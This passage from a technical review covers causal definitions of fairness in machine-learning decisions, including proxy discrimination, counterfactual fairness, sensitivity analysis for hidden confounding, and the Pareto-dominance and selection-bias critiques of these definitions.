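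### Proxy discrimination in computer science and law

The 2017 paper by Kilbertus and colleagues is widely cited. In June 2026, the Technical University of Munich's research portal listed 365 Scopus citations for it. But the idea of a proxy has proved hard to define. Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, compares the definitions in the literature by dividing them into elements. The two basic ones are proxy capacity, which a variable has if it could stand in for the protected attribute, and proxy use, which occurs if the variable influences the prediction.

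Most writers judge whether a variable can serve as a proxy by how well it predicts the attribute, whereas Kilbertus and colleagues require the attribute to cause the variable. Tschantz offers a counterexample in which an employer who wants to avoid workers with high healthcare costs asks applicants whether they are willing to gather shopping carts. Willingness is a reasonable proxy for low costs, but neither causes the other, because both result from good health. The causal requirement therefore excludes some variables that most people would call proxies. Kilbertus could drop the requirement without losing much, since his test for proxy discrimination works for any variable an analyst can set.

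Tschantz classes Kilbertus's definition of proxy use as one of total effects. Suppose a program computes a score by adding a proxy, P, to another feature, and raising P lowers that feature by the same amount. The total effect of P is zero, so the score passes, although P appears in the program's formula. If the program instead ignores P but uses a feature that copies it, the score fails. A rival definition by Anupam Datta and colleagues covers only what happens inside the program, so under it the first score fails and the second passes. Kilbertus's definition fits better with the concern about names, because an interviewer's rating can carry the influence of a name into a program that never receives the name.

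Tschantz doubts that any precise definition of a proxy can succeed. Nearly every interesting variable has some association with race, so a broad definition would rule out almost all classification, and a narrow one should be called something else. Kilbertus and colleagues avoid an overly broad definition by counting a descendant of A as a proxy only when someone labels it as one. Tschantz mentions this choice and then sets it aside, but the Kilbertus definition depends heavily on it. The choice also means that two auditors with the same graph can reach different verdicts.

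Courts have to make such choices too. Under European Union law, an employer can sometimes justify indirect discrimination, in which a neutral rule disadvantages a group, but almost never direct discrimination. In *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (2024), Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues argue that an algorithm can discriminate directly without receiving the protected attribute. Their test, adapted from Tschantz's two elements, requires that the program contain a criterion inextricably linked to the attribute and apply it so that someone is treated worse. They intend the test to find the clearest cases, and warn that a program it doesn't flag may still be unlawful.

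Their leading example is *Dekker*, in which the European Court of Justice held that a decision based on pregnancy was a decision on grounds of sex. The court regarded pregnancy and sex as inextricably linked. This view is closer to Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's constitutive relations than to an arrow in a causal graph, and it resolves Kilbertus's case of the pregnant applicant without anyone having to imagine her as a man.

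Weerts and colleagues also show that Kilbertus's notion of use can include indirect effects. They imagine a program that ranks software engineers mainly by years of programming experience and gives almost no weight to their university subject. Computer science students start programming earlier, so changing an applicant's subject would change their experience and thus their score. If someone had labelled the subject a proxy for gender, the ranking could count as proxy discrimination under Kilbertus's definition, even though the program hardly uses the subject itself.

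Alvarez and Ruggieri approach the problem through the comparator, the person whose treatment a court compares with that of the complainant. Their fictional Smithville University grants tenure on the number of publications alone. It turns down Clara, a mother with 12 papers, and Mike, who also has 12, but gives tenure to Vincent, who has 18. If everything except gender has to be equal, the comparator is Mike, and Clara has no case. If motherhood reduced her output by six papers, the comparator could be Vincent, and she may have a case. Alvarez and Ruggieri favour the second kind of comparison, which adjusts for the effects of gender. It requires estimating what Clara's record would have been had she been a man, the kind of counterfactual that the argument from modularity puts in doubt.

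Kilbertus's proxy test would give Clara limited help. Putting a man's name on her file would leave her with 12 papers, so Smithville would pass. If journal editors had turned down her papers because of her name, changing it from the start of her career would raise the count, and the test would detect that. But the test would miss the effect of the hours she spent on childcare, because changing her name would not give her those hours back.

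### An objection that holds even if race is a cause

In *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022) argue that causal criteria of fairness can leave everyone worse off, even if race is a cause like any other. In their example, a college can admit only a fixed share of applicants and knows only their race and test score. Race affects educational opportunities, which affect academic preparation. Opportunities and preparation both affect the test score. Preparation and the admission decision together determine who eventually graduates, from this college or another.

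The people with a stake in the decision value both graduates and diversity. For them, the value of admitting an applicant with features x is

u(x) = Pr(graduates if admitted | x) + λ,

where λ applies only to members of a group that the college wants to see better represented. If λ is 0.25, an applicant from that group with a 50% chance of graduating counts as much as another applicant with a 75% chance. The stakeholders may disagree about λ, so long as none of them gives it a negative value. A policy is strongly Pareto dominated if some other policy that admits no more people than the limit allows is better by every stakeholder's standard.

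Nilforoshan and colleagues simulated 100,000 applicants and looked for the best policy under each of five causal definitions of fairness. In every case, another policy produced both more graduates and more students from the target group. They then proved how generally this result holds.

| Definition | What it requires of the college | Are such policies strongly dominated? |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual equalized odds | Equal admission rates across groups among applicants who would graduate if admitted, and among those who would not | Almost always |
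| Conditional principal fairness | Equal rates among applicants who share certain features and would have the same outcomes if admitted and if rejected | Almost always |
| Counterfactual fairness | The same chance of admission for applicants if their race had been different | Almost always |
| Path-specific fairness | The same, but with race changed only along chosen paths | Almost always |
| Counterfactual predictive parity | Among rejected applicants, an equal share in each group who would have graduated if admitted | Under further assumptions, which include a lower graduation rate in the target group |

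"Almost always" means for all distributions of the data except a vanishingly small set, given some technical conditions. In the proof for counterfactual equalized odds, the efficient policies admit everyone above a cutoff, which may differ between groups. Requiring equal admission rates among applicants who would graduate ties one group's cutoff to the other's, and the limit on places then fixes both. Equal rates among applicants who would not graduate would therefore be a coincidence that a slight change in the data destroys. The same argument applies to ordinary equalized odds, so it is not a reason to return to statistical criteria.

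Counterfactual fairness has an even stranger result in the example, because it requires the college to admit everyone with the same probability. The applicant with the highest chance of admission must have a chance equal to the average for all the people they might have been in the other group. None of those people can have a higher chance, so they must all have the same chance as the applicant. If the applicant could have had any test score in the other group, those people make up the whole group, and the same reasoning then extends to everyone in the applicant's own group. If age, which has no causal link to race, were added to the example, the college could select by age but still not by test score.

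The lottery depends on how race affects scores. If race changed everyone's score by the same amount, the college could satisfy the definition with cutoffs that differed by that amount. This is why the score X − 7A in the hiring example can be counterfactually fair and still distinguish between applicants. Nilforoshan and colleagues think such uniform effects are the exception. That is plausible for test scores, so linear examples may make counterfactual fairness look more useful than it is.

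They list the 2017 paper among works that limit the effect of protected attributes on decisions, but none of their five definitions involves setting a proxy. A small addition to their example shows that the result does not carry over to proxy discrimination. If each applicant has a name that depends on race and the parents' taste and affects nothing else, a college that ignores names avoids proxy discrimination however it uses race and test scores. It can therefore choose the most efficient cutoffs. Ignoring names does not reduce efficiency, because once the college knows an applicant's race, the name contains no further information about graduation. Avoiding proxy discrimination might reduce efficiency if names also influenced test scores, but the theorems do not cover that case.

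Unresolved discrimination is more vulnerable to this criticism. If no variable in the admissions graph is resolving, the college can only hold a lottery, because its only information is race and a consequence of race. If it declares the test score resolving, it may rank applicants by score but may give no weight to race, since that would create a direct arrow from race to the decision. It therefore cannot set separate cutoffs for each group, which efficient policies generally need. People who object to any use of race in admissions would accept this restriction, but the theorems cover only stakeholders who judge a policy solely by which students it admits.

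## What happens when the assumed causal graph is wrong

Every example so far has come with the correct causal graph, but a real auditor has to draw the graph and can rarely confirm from data that it is right. Kilbertus and his colleagues conceded in their 2017 paper on discrimination that their framework needs a valid graph. In *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding* (2019), Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues measured how unfair a supposedly fair score becomes if two features share an unrecorded cause. The paper tests counterfactual fairness, which co-authors Matt Kusner and Ricardo Silva had helped to propose, rather than Kilbertus's own definitions.

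### Fairness under several candidate models

Kusner and Silva had already worked on a different answer. Russell, Kusner and colleagues (2017), in *When Worlds Collide*, started from the fact that experts disagree about causal models. One expert may think that race affects how much students study only because some of them need paid jobs, while another thinks there is also a direct effect. Instead of choosing between them, the analyst lists the candidate models and looks for a score that is nearly fair in all of them. In each model, changing an individual's protected attribute from a to a′ may move the prediction f by at most ε:

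|f(x<sub>A←a</sub>, a) − f(x<sub>A←a′</sub>, a′)| ≤ ε

Here x<sub>A←a′</sub> stands for the features the person would have had under a′, according to that model. If the model leaves some randomness in those features, the condition must hold with probability at least 1 − δ.

The hiring example shows why the condition has to be approximate. Suppose experts disagree about whether belonging to group 1 raises an applicant's rating, X, by 7 points in total or by 5. The score X − 7A is fair if the answer is 7, but if it is 5, moving an applicant from group 0 to group 1 lowers their score by 2 points. The score X − 6A is off by 1 point in either case. Halving that score would halve the error, but only a score that ignored the rating would remove it. Each additional model adds constraints, and in the limit only a constant score is exactly fair under every model.

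Russell and colleagues trained the score to predict the outcome while penalising any violation larger than ε, then chose the weakest penalty that met the condition. They tried this with two causal models of the law school records and two of the COMPAS data. Accuracy fell as they tightened ε, but the scores still did better than a constant prediction. They decided against averaging over the models, weighted by probability, because the average could still be very unfair to a particular person in one model or even in all of them.

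A reviewer for NeurIPS, the conference that published the paper, objected that the method still needs a finite list of known candidate models. Hidden common causes can have any strength, which makes that list hard to write.

### Measuring the effect of a hidden common cause

The 2019 method replaces the list with a single number, the correlation p between two error terms. Its main example uses the law school records, with race as A, earlier grades as G and the admission test as L. A influences G and L, and G influences L. The method compares a working model, in which the error terms are independent, with a confounded model that has the same arrows but correlated error terms. (The paper calls them Model A and Model B.)

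1. Fit the working model to the data.
2. Compute each student's residuals, which are the parts of G and L that the fitted equations do not explain, and train a score on them to predict first-year grades. If the working model is right, A does not influence the residuals, so the score is counterfactually fair.
3. Choose a value for p and fit the confounded model to the same data.
4. Use the confounded model to work out what each student's G and L would have been with a different A.
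5. Put these imagined figures through the working model's equations to obtain new residuals and a new prediction, R′.
6. Average the squared change in prediction over all n students: CFU = (1/n) Σ (R<sub>i</sub> − R<sub>i</sub>′)².

CFU stands for counterfactual unfairness. The analyst repeats steps 3 to 6 for larger correlations, up to a limit called p<sub>max</sub>, and plots the results. The analyst can also work backwards by choosing an unacceptable level of unfairness, finding the smallest correlation that produces it, and asking experts whether a hidden cause could be that strong. Statisticians have reasoned this way at least since Jerome Cornfield's work on smoking and lung cancer. They vary the strength of the hidden cause because they usually cannot estimate it from the data.

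With two features there is only one correlation, and the worst violation occurs at the limit. Three features have three correlations and ten have 45, so trying every combination soon becomes impossible. Setting every correlation to the limit does not work because some combinations cannot occur. If two features have uncorrelated errors, a third feature's error cannot have a correlation above about 0.71 with both. Kilbertus and colleagues therefore use gradient search, which starts from small random values and repeatedly adjusts the correlations in the direction that increases the violation fastest. The search can stop at a local peak, so the true worst case may be larger than the reported one.

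Kilbertus and colleagues tested the two-feature version on the law school records and the three-feature version on a 2014 survey of staff in the UK's National Health Service. The survey score predicted health from satisfaction with the job, the manager and the organisation, again with race as A. In both datasets, the violation jumped as soon as the correlation moved away from zero, stayed roughly level, and rose again near 1. In the law school data, the violation was roughly level from about 0.1 to 0.9, and negative correlations produced smaller violations than positive ones. Kilbertus and colleagues attributed the final rise to numerical instability and suspected that a small misspecification of the model caused the initial jump.

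The violations were always below the figures for two ordinary predictors, one that used race and one that left it out. This comparison is weaker than it looks because, for the ordinary predictors, the researchers measured the average squared distance from the fair score's predictions on the real data, without changing anyone's race. A predictor that predicted half a point more than the fair score for every student would have an "unfairness" of 0.25 on this measure, even if changing a student's race did not affect its predictions.

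### When a hidden common cause matters

A small calculation, which is not in the paper, makes the results easier to interpret. Suppose that grades and test scores follow these equations:

G = A + δ<sub>G</sub>

L = A + G + δ<sub>L</sub>

The error terms follow bell curves with variance 1, are independent of A, and have a correlation of 0.5 because of a hidden common cause. Students with unexpectedly good grades therefore tend to have unexpectedly good test scores. The working model attributes this to the grades and fits L = 0.5A + 1.5G. Both weights are wrong, but the residual is

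L − 0.5A − 1.5G = δ<sub>L</sub> − 0.5δ<sub>G</sub>,

which does not contain A. Changing a student's A leaves the residual where it was, so the score is still counterfactually fair.

The two mistakes cancel because the graph contains every possible arrow, which makes the working model and the confounded model two ways of writing the same equations. This is also true of the polynomial equations in the experiments. Both experimental graphs contained every possible arrow, so correlated errors alone should have produced no violation. But the researchers also penalised large weights when fitting the models, which can make the two fits disagree. This penalty, or numerical error, is a more likely source of the measured violations than confounding. The researchers suspected something similar about the initial jump, but this explanation applies to the whole curve.

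In linear models, this robustness arises because using these residuals amounts to subtracting each group's average from every feature, which requires no graph. Counterfactual fairness is then equivalent to demographic parity, as in the hiring example.

The result changes if the graph has no arrow from A to L. Let A be a fair coin toss with values 0 and 1, and let the test be L = G + δ<sub>L</sub>, with no direct effect of A. The working model correctly omits that arrow and fits L from G alone. The variance of G is 0.25 + 1 = 1.25 and its covariance with δ<sub>L</sub> is 0.5, so the fitted slope is 1 + 0.5/1.25 = 1.4. Changing A from 0 to 1 raises both G and L by 1, which shifts the residual L − 1.4G by −0.4. If the score is this residual, the squared violation is 0.16.

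Kilbertus and colleagues note in passing that the data can reveal the confounding here. If A affects the test only through grades, dividing the gap between the groups in L by the gap in G gives the true slope, 1, and its difference from 1.4 shows that there is a hidden cause. But this inference assumes that the graph is right to omit an arrow from A directly to the test. The same data could arise with no hidden cause if A lowered test scores directly by 0.5 and each point of G raised them by 1.5.

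Omitting an arrow that exists can be worse. If the errors in the original equations are uncorrelated but the working model omits the direct effect of A on L, the fitted slope is 1.2. Changing A then moves the residual by 0.8, so the squared violation is 0.64. In these examples, drawing the arrow from A to L would prevent the violation whether the mistake was overlooking a hidden cause or omitting the arrow.

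Applying the 2017 definitions can go wrong even when the graph includes every arrow. If G is a proxy in the first pair of equations, with correlated errors, the analyst should subtract G from L to remove its influence, but the fitted slope leads them to subtract 1.5G. The score then falls by 0.5 for every unit added to the proxy. If G is instead a resolving variable, the analyst should subtract A's full direct effect on L, which is 1, but subtracts only 0.5. The same hidden cause that leaves counterfactual fairness intact therefore makes both of Kilbertus's repairs fail. The 2019 paper sketches how to adapt the method to chosen paths, but its experiments do not test this adaptation.

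### People missing from the data

All of these calculations assume that A is independent of the error terms. Even the confounded model lets the errors depend only on each other, not on A. Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022) argue in *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness* that this assumption usually fails because of how people come to be in a dataset.

In the law school records, the assumption implies that if the men who applied had been born female, their grades and test scores would have looked like those of the women who applied. But some of those men might never have applied if they had been women. Fawkes and colleagues also imagine a disability that halves the time a person can study. Anyone who applies to law school despite it is probably exceptional, and would have done even better without it. The usual method compares them with an average applicant without the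 disability, so a "fair" score treats an exceptional candidate as average.

Fawkes and colleagues derive a test that can sometimes prove the assumption false by comparing how often men and women in the general population end up in a dataset. In Adult, a widely used set of US census records, women appear at about 0.475 times the rate of men. For the assumption to hold, every woman's chance of inclusion would have to be about 2.1 times higher if she had been born male. But Adult includes everyone in the census who meets certain conditions, such as earning more than $100 a year, so a woman who meets them already has a 100% chance of inclusion, and it can't go any higher. No model that keeps sex independent of the errors can therefore give the right counterfactuals for these data. Nabi and Shpitser used Adult in their income experiment, and Fawkes and colleagues point out that the dataset doesn't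 meet the method's requirements.

Fawkes and colleagues conclude that such a model gives an analyst demographic parity among the people in the dataset, without any causal guarantee. This also limits the value of drawing every arrow in the causal graph, because subtracting group averages cannot correct for the absence of people who never applied. They confine their formal argument to sex at birth, which is roughly random in the whole population. They consider the assumption even less plausible for race, which is associated with a family's education and neighbourhood from birth.

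### Later sensitivity analyses

In his thesis, Kilbertus acknowledges that the 2019 method assumes all the arrows between observed variables are correct. He calls for versions that handle larger systems, allow more flexible limits on confounding and account for wrong arrows. A correct graph would not be enough either, because even experiments cannot confirm the structural equations, as Loftus, Russell and colleagues point out in *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018). Varying p also cannot settle what it means to change someone's race.

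Other researchers have continued the work on hidden causes. *Causal Fairness under Unobserved Confounding* (Schröder, Frauen and Feuerriegel, 2023) proposes a neural-network sensitivity framework and cites both of Kilbertus's papers. Outside fairness, *Sensitivity Analysis to Unobserved Confounding with Copula-based Normalizing Flows* (2025) uses a design similar to Kilbertus's. Its method uses one number between −1 and 1 to describe how much of the association between a cause and an outcome comes from hidden factors, and gives bounds on the causal effect.

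*Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems* (2026) applies sensitivity analysis to fairness audits. In one test, the audit had found a system non-compliant because its measured unfairness exceeded a threshold of 0.05. When the assumed strength of confounding was raised from 0 to 1.5, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval was about 0.21, so the verdict stood. Someone who knows the subject has to judge whether 1.5 represents a strong hidden cause, and the result is only as reassuring as that judgment allows. A finding of discrimination is also easier to defend this way than a finding of fairness, because it requires only that the lowest plausible estimate stay above the threshold, whereas a finding of fairness requires the highest plausible estimate to stay below it.

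Critics of causal criteria might conclude that statistical ones are safer because they need no graph. Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *The Fragility of Fairness*, give reasons to doubt this. They examined 14 standard datasets for three problems:

- The recorded outcome differs from the one that matters, as when a court's records show new convictions instead of new crimes.
- Some people or outcomes are missing, as when a bank knows about repayment only for the applicants it accepted.
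- Another policy of the same organisation affects the outcome, as when a bank's interest rates make some loans harder to repay.

Every dataset had at least one of these problems, and about 60% had all three. The researchers then calculated how far a predictor trained to satisfy a statistical criterion could actually be from satisfying it. For equalized odds on the Adult data, wrong outcomes for 5% of people and another 5% missing from the data were enough to make the worst-case violation as large as possible. Demographic parity was affected least, as one would expect, because it does not use the true outcome.

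These are worst cases, and the actual errors may be much smaller. But an auditor who wants a narrower range has to add assumptions about how the errors arose, in the form of a causal graph. This supports the view in Kilbertus's thesis that researchers should "become comfortable with potentially untestable modeling assumptions" and discuss them with experts in the subject. Fawkes and colleagues warn that a sensitivity analysis built on unrealistic assumptions can create a false sense of security, which applies to Kilbertus's method too. They advise analysts to begin with as few assumptions as possible and then check which additions change the result.
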